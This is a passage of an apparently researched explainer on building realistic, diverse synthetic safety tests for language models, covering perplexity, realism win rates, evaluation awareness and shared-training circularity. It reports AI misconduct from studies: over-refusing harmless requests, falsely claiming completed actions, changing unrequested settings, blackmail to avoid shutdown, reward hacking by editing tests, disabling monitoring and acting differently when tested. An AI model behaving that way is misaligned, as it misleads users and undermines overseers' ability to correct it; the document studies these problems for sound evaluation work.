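Rewarding diversity cut the number of failures found by more than 40% and raised the share of clusters reached by about ten points. The study's conclusion calls the failure rates comparable, which doesn't match these counts. Random sampling reached the most clusters, even without a reward for diversity, because nothing drew it towards failures it had already found. Across all five systems, including in-car assistants, the best diversified version and random sampling both reached 78% of clusters, compared with 72% for the search that targeted only failures.

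Comparing equal-sized samples of failures favours methods that find few. Against GPT-oss-120b, the search that targeted only failures found 155 on average and random sampling found 21, so the comparison discarded most of the 155. It measures how varied a typical batch of failures is, but not how many kinds of failure an evaluator would have found after two hours. The less diverse method might find more kinds because it finds more failures.

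The number of clusters is also an imperfect count of faults. For the in-car assistant running on GPT-5, an expert from BMW read 20 tests from each cluster and merged related clusters until six types of failure remained. In one type, the assistant refused harmless requests such as "kill the fan", apparently because the word "kill" looked dangerous. In another, it claimed to have done something it had not, as when a driver complained about blaring headlights and it wrongly reported that it had turned them off. In a third, it changed settings nobody had mentioned, such as the windows when the driver had asked only about the climate control and a heated seat. Clustering puts each exchange in a single group, so it would count an answer with two of these faults only once.

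## Natural prompts and realistic tests

A highly varied test suite can still consist of questions that no user would type. Naturalness is how closely a single prompt resembles what real users write. Realism is how closely a whole test, including its system prompt, tools and later turns, resembles real use. Both matter because a target model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with the public, and because tidy prompts may be easier to answer safely than the ones people send.

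A test can be unrealistic even when its prompts are natural. An evaluator might copy a message from a pharmacy helpline's records, such as "forgot my bp tablet this mornin do i take 2 tonite". But if the system prompt includes a note that no pharmacist will read the answers, and the caller then asks for a slightly larger dose in each of ten messages, the target has good evidence that it is being tested. A realistic test can also contain unnatural prompts. For example, a pharmacy's software might send the target a form with fields for the drug, the dose and the time of the last tablet. People don't write to helplines that way, but a test that reproduces the form matches what the target receives in use.

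### What perplexity rewards

The cheapest measure of naturalness comes from token probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A four-token prompt with a total probability of 0.001 has a perplexity of 0.001^(−1/4), or about 5.6. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain at each step as if it had to choose among 5.6 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity indicates that text is predictable, though people often read it as a sign of fluency. Real users' prompts are harder to predict than text written by language models.

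Suppose the scoring model gives each of the eight tokens in a question a probability of 0.2, so the perplexity is 5. If the caller misspells one word and that token's probability drops to 0.0001, the perplexity rises to about 13. A filter that discards everything above 10 would remove this question but keep "Can I take it? Can I take it? Can I take it?", because each repetition is easier to predict than the last.

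*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) lists the perplexity of several sample texts under a 13-billion-parameter model. The lowest scores went to a repetitive text and one with very simple words and sentences, and the highest went to a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place. Unexpected words raise the score most in short texts, such as helpline questions, because there is little context to predict from. Real users also depart from the conventions a scoring model has learned. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), people in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, often write in lower or mixed case and make a fair number of typing errors.

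Text from chat models tends to have lower perplexity than text from people. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal stories written by people had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, a small older model. Rewrites of the same stories averaged 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) reports a larger gap. Text from a Mistral model used to make machine-written text sound human scored 9.03, while human text scored 23.69. Polishing drafts with a chat model, as BARE does, is therefore likely to remove some of their human irregularity.

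One fix is to penalise repetition. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of two-word runs that are distinct and divides the result by the logarithm of the perplexity. "Can I take it" repeated three times contains 11 two-word runs, of which 4 are distinct. If its perplexity is 3, it scores (4 ÷ 11)² ÷ ln 3, or 0.12. The caller's misspelled question has no repeated runs and a perplexity of 13, so it scores 1 ÷ ln 13, or 0.39. This puts the two in the right order, but the spelling mistake still lowers the question's score considerably, from 0.62 to 0.39.

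Matching the perplexity of human-written prompts is safer than minimizing perplexity. The evaluator can compute the perplexity of 200 real helpline questions and check that her generated questions spread over a similar range. She can compare typing errors, capitalization and length in the same way.

### Scoring real prompts with the generator

Perplexity is more useful for measuring how well the generator predicts real prompts. A generator that gives real callers' messages a high probability will often write messages like them. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Flipping the Dialogue* to develop models that play the user. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each WildChat conversation, then fine-tuned Llama base models to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. The training set had about 344,000 conversations, and the 8-billion-parameter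 model took 227 hours to train on four GPUs.

The table shows each model's perplexity on real users' messages when the model is given the summary of the user's aim. None of the models was trained on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations.

| Model (8 billion parameters) | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 chat | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| User model, fine-tuned from the base model | 4.33 | 7.42 |

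Before any further training, the base model was worse than the chat model at predicting what users write. After fine-tuning, however, user models that started from a base model reached lower perplexity than those that started from a chat model. Naous and colleagues suggest that assistant training, much of it on synthetic data, moves a model away from the way people write.

An evaluator could rank candidate generators by their perplexity on her 200 real questions. Because perplexity is an average per token, she should compare only models that split text into tokens the same way, or divide each model's total log-probability by the number of characters instead.

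Naous and colleagues also ran 2,000 opening messages from each model through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text. Its average estimate of the chance that a person wrote a message was about 90% for real users, 77% to 81% for models trained on users' messages, and at most 3% for chat models told to act as users. They tested only messages of 50 to 200 tokens, because Pangram needs that much text to be reliable. Most questions in the medication suite would be too short for it.

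Simulated users that behave unnaturally can make a target look better than it is. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the fine-tuned user model did. The user model tended to paraphrase its request and reveal it a little at a time. These are not safety tasks, but a target that handles a complete medication question well could fail on a vaguely worded one.

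### Asking a judge to pick the real one

In a discrimination test, a judge sees a real prompt and a generated one in random order and guesses which one a person wrote. The generator's score is the share of pairs in which the judge guesses wrong. At 50%, the judge does no better than chance.

A judge that takes the generated prompt for the real one 83% of the time separates the two as reliably as a judge that does so 17% of the time, but with the labels reversed, so a score above 50% is no better than 50%. A score of 50% may also come from a weak judge, or from a suite in which half the prompts always fool the judge and the other half never do. The evaluator should therefore test the judge on some obvious fakes and look at the scores of individual prompts. With 100 pairs, a true rate of 50% can easily produce a measured score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

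The realism win rate applies the same idea to a whole test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked a judge model to rank an audit transcript and a real one by realism. They compared each audit with 25 or 30 different real transcripts.

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic) ÷ (all pairs)

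They preferred pairs to a direct rating because Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked to rate single transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), gave mostly extreme ratings and sometimes confidently called real coding sessions tests. They also tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts, but this was expensive, and the judge could pick out the audit just because it differed from the others, for instance in length, without knowing what a test looks like.

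Comparing transcripts in pairs doesn't entirely remove that problem, because the win rate still depends on which real transcripts the evaluator chooses. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another and found that Sonnet 4.5 judged harmful WildChat conversations the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A test about misusing sleeping tablets may therefore win well under half of its comparisons with ordinary conversations, even if it is perfectly lifelike. The fair comparison is with real conversations on similarly risky subjects, which are harder to obtain.

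### Base models that write like users

A 2026 experiment tested whether base models could write prompts that pass for real ones, and whether those prompts would make Petri's audits more realistic. The researchers took the first user message from many WildChat conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model, write a short description of each. They then fine-tuned two base models to produce the message from its description, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 on 20,000. They did not fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, but gave it many example pairs followed by a new description so that it would continue the pattern.

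For each of 100 held-out messages, Claude Opus 4.5 saw the real message and one generated from the same description, and tried to pick the real one. It mistook generated messages for real ones far more often with all three generators than with Haiku. Haiku's prompts were easy to spot even when its instruction contained many real examples.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using base models, because Haiku also differs from the 405-billion-parameter Llama in size, developer and training data, and Opus may be especially good at recognising the style of another Claude model. Naous and colleagues' Llama comparison is clearer evidence that a base model is the better starting point, because it held size and developer fixed, though it covered only small models.

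The generators also had to follow the description, because a test suite needs that control. A judge model found that the fine-tuned models did this better than the one working from examples, and that DeepSeek did it best. The researchers then tried 45 real requests that one of them had typed into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the generators became less convincing and followed the descriptions less closely. The Llama model working from examples got much worse, and DeepSeek held up best, though with wide error margins. Pharmacy helpline questions are also quite different from WildChat conversations, so the evaluator would do better to use helpline questions as her examples or training data than to borrow a generator trained on general chat.

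In the second part of the experiment, the researchers gave a Petri auditor, Sonnet 4.5, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model as a tool. The auditor sent Llama a description and the number of candidate messages to generate, then chose one to send to the target, Sonnet 4. The researchers ran ten audits of up to 30 turns on each of five sycophancy scenarios. They did the same with ordinary Petri, with a filter that rejects unrealistic messages, and with a file of real user messages that the auditor could consult. A Sonnet 4.5 judge compared the transcripts with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation.

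The tool raised the average win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the difference. The win rate of the full transcripts did not improve.

To find out why, the researchers read the judge's written reasoning and picked out three features that it often gave as signs of a test. Another model then counted how often each came up:

- *Unrealistic user behaviour*, such as a user in crisis who writes long, coherent and detailed messages. The tool cut mentions of this from 21% of transcripts to 7%.
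- *A clean narrative arc*, in which the conversation escalates neatly towards the point of the test. This stayed common.
- *Harmful content* that looks like a probe of the model's limits. This stayed common too.

When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited harmful content but rarely the other two features. Real users also raise harmful subjects, so harmful content is a poor clue, while a tidy plot is a good one. The researchers concluded that better single messages would not make Petri's tests realistic and that auditors should plan more natural conversations.

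This is a reasonable reading, but a judge's written reasoning may not show what decided its answer, and the researchers chose the three features after skimming that reasoning. The tool may also have been a poor fit for later turns, because it received only a description, not the conversation, and its examples were all opening messages. The researchers also gave the auditor the generator that was worse at following descriptions. A user model that reads the whole conversation, like the one Naous and colleagues trained, might do better, but nobody seems to have tried one in a safety audit.

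Two simpler remedies had already failed. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a file of real messages from vulnerable users as inspiration, but this barely made its opening messages more realistic. The base-model tool's developers also tried training a generator and a detector against each other in alternating steps, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each. Training never stabilized, and they gave up quickly, partly because the fine-tuned generators already seemed good enough.

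### Stated awareness and the ability to detect a test

Evaluation awareness has two measures, which can move in different directions. The first, stated awareness, is the share of transcripts in which the target mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. The second is how accurately the target distinguishes tests from real use when asked, measured by a realism win rate or a direct question.

In a study of coding agents that might sabotage safety research, the UK AI Security Institute measured both how often models mentioned a possible test and how well they could identify tests (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). When the models could reason first, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, against 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When asked to pick out the tests, Opus was slightly better, by two to three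 percentage points in some settings. Stated awareness alone would have made Opus seem much easier to fool. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but Souly and colleagues couldn't read its full reasoning, so its score of zero is weak evidence about whether it suspected one.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats how often a target says it is being tested as a lower bound on its awareness, and its ability to identify a test when asked as closer to an upper bound. A target can suspect a test without writing it down. It can also pick the test out of a pair without having wondered about it during the conversation, because the question raises the possibility.

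A model's activations can be used to measure how test-like a prompt is. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a vector from the mean difference between activations on test-related and deployment-related texts, much as one builds a steering vector, and measured how far each prompt's activations pointed along it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best general-purpose vector separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. When they applied it to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception, it classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in each set as test-like.

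With an AUROC of 0.816, the vector still makes many errors, and it may partly track how a prompt is formatted or worded. The prompts it classified as tests often had more structured formatting, and it could misclassify real users' mathematics questions because they look like benchmark problems. Using the vector also requires white-box access to the target model. If the target is closed, the evaluator could only screen her test suite on an open model and hope that both models react to similar cues.

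### Making the setting realistic

Petri 2.0 contains a realism filter, a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic based the filter on Souly and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of cue. Environment-driven cues come from sloppy simulation, such as tools that return inconsistent results. Task-driven cues come from the situation under test, such as an assistant with unusual authority and conflicting goals. The filter should remove environment-driven cues and keep task-driven ones, though the boundary is often unclear.

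On Claude models, the filter alone cut stated awareness by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the audit briefs alone cut it by 21.7%, and doing both cut it by 47.3%. These reductions are relative. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall as well but had no firm evidence of how much.

Kissane and colleagues went further and let their auditor search a library of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual use and adapt them. They tested this on five scenarios about reward hacking, which here means changing a failing test instead of fixing the code. The average win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Complaints that the audit was "too clean" became much less common in the judge's reasoning, but mentions of inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had more detail to keep track of.

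Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic audits as in the ordinary ones. Realism may still matter in general, because the realistic audits were detectable about two times in three, and a target might behave differently only once it is nearly sure that nobody is testing it.

Realistic material helped little in a more dramatic scenario, where the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near 0% with the library. Rewriting the brief to make the story more plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library as well raised it only to 19.3%.

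Souly and colleagues found the same limit. They copied Claude Code's system prompt and tools into their version of Petri and had it re-create ordinary tasks from the institute's coding sessions. No model could reliably tell the re-created sessions from the real ones, and the best was 62% accurate. Sabotage scenarios run in the same setup were still easy to recognise as tests, and the models cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

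DISH, from Ahlqvist and colleagues, runs the target inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, instead of imitating one. It intercepts the traffic between agent and model, so the system prompt, tools and reminders are genuine, while the auditor still controls the user and the tool results. On 24 coding briefs, the win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Gains on three other targets were not statistically significant, and stated awareness stayed about the same.

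Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each result with the original session. Even then, neither DISH nor their other method, critique refinement, reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. Souly and colleagues had come close to 50% on ordinary tasks. The two studies used different methods and models, but newer models are probably better at noticing simulated environments, and techniques that worked on earlier ones may now be less effective.

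### Critique refinement

Critique refinement adjusts the auditor's actions rather than the environment. It uses extra computation on every turn and additional copies of the target model as critic and selector.

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation so far and the draft, and writes advice on how to make it look more like real use.
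3. The auditor rewrites the draft using that advice.
4. Another copy of the target model sees both versions and picks the one that seems to come from real use. The winner goes into the next round of criticism.
5. Several chains of this kind can run in parallel, each from its own first draft. Their winners meet in a knockout, and the auditor sends the overall winner.

In the main experiment, four chains ran for two rounds each at every turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor and used 149 of the Petri 2.0 briefs. Each target judged its own audits, and the table gives the resulting realism win rates.

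| Target | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The relative gains are large, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised more than 90% of audits. The figures may also overstate the method's benefit, because the same model picks the winning drafts and scores the finished audit.

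Adding rounds of critique helped much more than adding chains. A single chain of 16 rounds raised the win rate on Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 34%, while extra drafts without critique barely changed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain that improvements accumulate because each critique removes a particular fault, whereas a new draft is only another sample from the same auditor, with the same tendencies.

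They also compared critique refinement with longer audits on a similar budget, which let the auditor take up to 235 turns and try several approaches. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic approach in each long audit reached 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same comparisons. The long audits would have appeared to reach 26% if they had used the same real transcripts to choose the most realistic approach and to score it. Anyone who generates many tests and keeps the most realistic ones should score them on transcripts not used to choose them. The long audits were better at provoking bad behaviour, however, and Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend them if that is the only aim.

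An earlier version asked the target model whether each transcript was an audit or real use, and kept the draft with the highest token probability of "real use". In a comparison on Sonnet 4.6, this raised the win rate from 12% to 29%, choosing between pairs raised it to 30%, and asking the model to write its probability as a number raised it to 37%. Access to the target's token probabilities therefore seems unnecessary here.

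In another run of the probability version, with 11 rounds, the win rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 66% to 83%. Haiku already judged the audits more lifelike than real conversations, and refinement widened the difference. This helps keep Haiku from suspecting a test, but it also makes the audits easier to distinguish from real use.

### Where realism conflicts with control

Critique refinement makes audits drift from their briefs. A judge scored each audit's adherence to its brief from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.89 to 0.79 with 16 rounds on Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.88 to 0.73 with only four chains of two rounds on GPT-5.5. An audit that abandons its subject can easily look more like ordinary use, so Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the comparison on the briefs where adherence had hardly fallen, and the gains in realism remained.

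To find out why GPT-5.5 lost so much more adherence, they replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, as the target, the critic or the selector. They ran eight rounds of refinement on the ten briefs where adherence had fallen most. Adherence recovered only when Opus was the critic. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific aim of the audit in about 9% of its critiques, against 49% for Opus, so the auditor kept receiving suggestions unrelated to the purpose of the test. Opus also refused more often to give advice on high-stakes scenes, which helped preserve adherence but made the scenes somewhat less realistic.

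GPT-5.5 often supplied a finished rewrite for the auditor to paste in, which seemed another possible cause. When Ahlqvist and colleagues forbade this, adherence was 0.43, compared with 0.49 before, so the finished rewrites were probably not the cause. The comparison covered only ten briefs, but it suggests showing the critic the purpose of the test and requiring it to name what the edit must preserve.

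Refinement also changed what the audits found. Audits of every target became less direct, built up more slowly and ran longer. Concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. In one brief, the target was the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the ordinary version, the system prompt stated this openly, the user asked for MDMA, and every target refused. In the refined version, the shop looked like any other. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused, but Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and ranked the sellers before stopping a turn later, a weakness that the ordinary version had missed and a real customer could have found.

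The fall in GPT-5.5's score is harder to interpret. In another brief, the target monitors emissions at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it finds falsified reports, receives an order to stand down and alerts the regulator anyway. In the refined audit, nobody gives that order, no falsified report is about to go out and a manager is available, so GPT-5.5 raises one authorised alert and writes up its findings. It may have behaved better because the audit was more realistic, or only because the conditions that triggered the misbehaviour were gone. Petri 2.0 had the same problem on a smaller scale, as some targets overlooked opportunities for misbehaviour after Anthropic made them less obvious.

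Controlling a conversation can also make it less natural. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat conversations averaged 4.31 turns, while those generated by a model prompted with a scenario for the user averaged 8.62. Limiting the length brought the average down to 4.45, but a conversation of the right length can still have an unrealistically tidy plot.

Some cues that reveal a test cannot be removed because they are part of what is being tested. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt to disguise scenarios in which an AI agent discovers that its managers' goal conflicts with its own and that it could disable its monitoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, estimated a probability of 0.90 to 0.98 that these were tests. The researchers lengthened the prompts, softened the dilemmas and added jargon and typing errors, but the estimate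 fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Further rewriting changed the scenarios so much that they no longer tested anything useful. The judge most often cited the contradiction between the system prompt and the later instructions, which was the point of the test, and did so in 97% of cases. A reader who had worked on similar evaluations replied that Claude's estimates tend to jump between high and low values, so even a small drop might mean real progress.

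Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven suspicion need not invalidate a test. If the same situation arises in use, the target will probably be just as suspicious there, so its behaviour in the test will still be representative. This argument applies to the medication suite. A request for sleeping tablets on a neighbour's prescription looks like a test to some models, but real callers may make it too, so the evaluator should keep it. She can then concentrate on the system prompt, the follow-up messages and the wording, where clues to the test would give the target information it wouldn't get from a real caller.

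## Why shared training can make a test circular

A suite of lifelike prompts can still miss the questions the target answers badly. Suppose the generator and the target in the medication suite come from the same developer, and neither has learned that St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, can stop the contraceptive pill from working. When the evaluator asks for 50 questions about taking herbal remedies alongside prescriptions, the generator writes about ginger, garlic capsules and chamomile tea. The target answers every question safely, so the suite shows no failures on the topic, while real callers who take St John's wort get bad advice.

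The argument behind this example has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A generator mostly writes what its training makes likely.
2. Models with shared training have overlapping blind spots.
3. The generator therefore rarely writes the prompts on which the target fails, and the pass rate is too high.

Suppose 4% of real callers' questions fall in the target's blind spot, where it fails half the time, and it fails on 1% of all other questions. Its failure rate in use is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 3.0%. If only 0.5% of the generated questions fall in the blind spot, the test suite's failure rate is about 1.2%.

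An unrelated generator also misses some questions, but its omissions aren't particularly connected to the target's failures. It may just as easily omit questions that the target would have answered safely, which makes the pass rate too low. A test is circular only if the omissions and the failures have a common cause.

### How far the argument holds

Premise 1 fits a generator that writes without guidance. An evaluator who adds St John's wort to the grid will get questions about it, even if the generator would rarely have raised it, but she has to think of it first. She can also supply source documents. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) points out that a generator given a paragraph can turn it into a question that the target has to answer from memory. With a pharmacist's table of drug interactions, the generator could write about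 combinations that it never learned were dangerous. Search methods such as Rainbow Teaming keep prompts that make the target fail, but the generator still writes every variant, so its tendencies limit which prompts the search can find.

Premise 2 is weaker for safety than for knowledge because most of a chat model's safety behaviour comes from training after the base stage, which differs between developers and versions. Two chat models with the same base model may therefore refuse different requests.

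The base model may still matter where safety training has gaps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. At the time, most of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without software tools. The researchers hypothesise that in poorly covered situations, a model falls back on what base training taught it about how an AI in such a story behaves. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also attributes unsafe behaviour in safety-trained models to their base models. If this is right, models that share a base will be most alike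 in situations that safety training left out, which is also where a test is most likely to find failures.

This inference is open to two objections. First, asking a question takes less knowledge than answering it. Second, as *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) notes, language models can write material that they struggle to reason about. A generator that has never learned about the interaction could still write "can i take st johns wort with the pill", because people ask that online.

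A generator closely related to the target may also find its weaknesses better than an unrelated one. ASTRAL's generator did well against its own model, GPT-3.5, largely because it could imitate prompts that had already made that model fail. Critique refinement uses copies of the target for a similar reason. The circularity problem therefore applies mainly to unguided generation, and even there its severity depends on what the generator and target have in common. They may share gaps in knowledge or a writing style, or the test prompts may resemble the target's safety training.

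### Shared gaps in knowledge

The best evidence on shared gaps comes from multiple-choice tests, where two models can choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, a pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 open models and a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

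In the second set, pairs of models from the same developer agreed about 7 points more often, and pairs with the same architecture about 8 points more often. In the first set, agreement was 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, but only 2.2 points higher when the models shared a developer. Accurate models thus tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them.

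Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with CAPA, a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA compares their agreement with that of two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples an answer from its own probabilities. Suppose there are four options and each model gives the right one a probability of 0.7 on average. Chance agreement is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.25. A value of 0 would mean the models are independent. The measure also works without token probabilities if the evaluator assigns 1 to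 the chosen answer and 0 to the rest. She could use it on a set of pharmacology questions to find a generator whose mistakes overlap little with the target's.

When models choose the same wrong answer, the overlap may overstate their shared ignorance, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. The answer format can also make errors overlap. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. Rotating the options showed that the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Without one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, only a weaker pattern remained.

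All three studies measured models' answers. The St John's wort example also depends on models writing fewer questions about things they get wrong, which none of the studies tested.

Shared gaps can affect the judge even without such a step. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. If the judge has also never learned about St John's wort, it will pass the target's bad advice even when a pharmacist wrote the question.

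### Shared style

Chat models tend to write complete, orderly and explicit prompts, which may be easier for any chat model to handle, even one unrelated to the generator. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) shows how style can distort membership inference, which tries to establish whether a text was part of a model's training data. Tests that use synthetic text for comparison can end up detecting machine-written text instead, and this effect was consistent across model sizes and architectures.

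Gill and colleagues measured how much easier a test becomes when a model writes it. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA, which is about the implications of negated statements, and DROP, which requires counting, comparing and arithmetic. They kept only questions that one of the researchers judged valid and that at least two of three human readers answered the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with the right answer.

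| Target | CondaQA, people | CondaQA, GPT-4 Turbo | DROP, people | DROP, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. On DROP, the three OpenAI models gained 20.7 points on average and the two others 21.0, so sharing a developer with the generator made almost no difference. On CondaQA, the OpenAI models gained 9.3 points on average and the others 3.0, although GPT-4 Turbo itself also gained only 3.0.

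Results on a stricter CondaQA score, which requires correct answers on all four versions of a passage, look more like a family advantage. The OpenAI models gained 6 to 11 points, while Qwen lost 1 and Llama lost 15. But at most about 83 generated CondaQA questions passed the validity check, so any of these scores could be several points off. The small sample also makes it hard to interpret the change in ranking on plain accuracy, where GPT-4o moved from last place to first.

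There may also be a simpler explanation for why the generated DROP questions were easier. The original question writers had to make sure that BiDAF, an older reading model, could not answer their questions, but GPT-4 Turbo did not have to meet this condition. Gill and colleagues also suspect that the step-by-step instructions they needed to get valid questions made the questions easier.

Expert review would not have caught the problem. When 16 language researchers compared the two kinds of question without knowing who wrote them, they preferred GPT-4 Turbo's somewhat more often, because those followed the guidelines more closely. The pharmacist who checks the medication suite could likewise approve every question without noticing that the suite is too easy.

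In safety testing, the best-known comparison found the opposite. The 2022 test set by Perez and colleagues includes questions about whether an AI is inclined to seek power, some written by people and some by an early version of Claude. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, a gap of 63 percentage points. Across all 16 categories in the set, the average gap was 23 points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

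An older model related to Haiku wrote the questions that made Haiku look dangerous, which is the opposite of what the circularity argument implies. The comparison shows how much the choice of author can change a result, but not which result is right. The human-written questions also had errors and missing parts, and a judge model rated them lower on average than the model-written ones (7.2 against 8.1 out of 10).

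These models are now outdated, and better generators seem to reduce the problem. With newer models as generators, the average gap shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only after researchers extracted the main topics of the human questions and asked the generators for questions on those topics. Much of the gap probably came from differences in topic.

### Prompts that resemble safety training

Developers often produce safety-training prompts with the same methods that evaluators use for tests. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training prompts that a model generated by working down from topic to subtopic to a specific intention, then to a request from a particular type of user, with a target length drawn from four bands. This method closely resembles the medication grid. An evaluator who has never seen the developer's data could therefore still test the target on the kind of prompts it was trained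 on.

This fault differs from contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) separates the two in a study of Korean dialects. The evaluation checked for the same list of dialect features that the software producing the training data had used. Scores rose although no test item had leaked, so a search for copied questions would have missed the problem.

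Safety training may also tie refusals to the wording of the training prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to refuse when they see certain verbal cues, some of them harmless, and so turn down harmless requests that contain them. Models probably also answer harmful requests that lack those cues. If the training prompts about overdoses all named a drug and asked for "the maximum dose", the target may refuse every test prompt with that wording but answer a user who writes "how many of the little white ones is too many".

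Kutasov and colleagues tested what happens when training resembles the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the blackmail tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 transcripts reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a data set three times as large brought it to about 1%. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller data set, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the tests and better on the audits.

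Tests that resemble a model's training data can make a safety problem look nearly solved when it isn't. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. This can happen even if the generator and target share no training, because two developers who follow similar recipes will produce similar prompts.

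### Generators that refuse or soften the request

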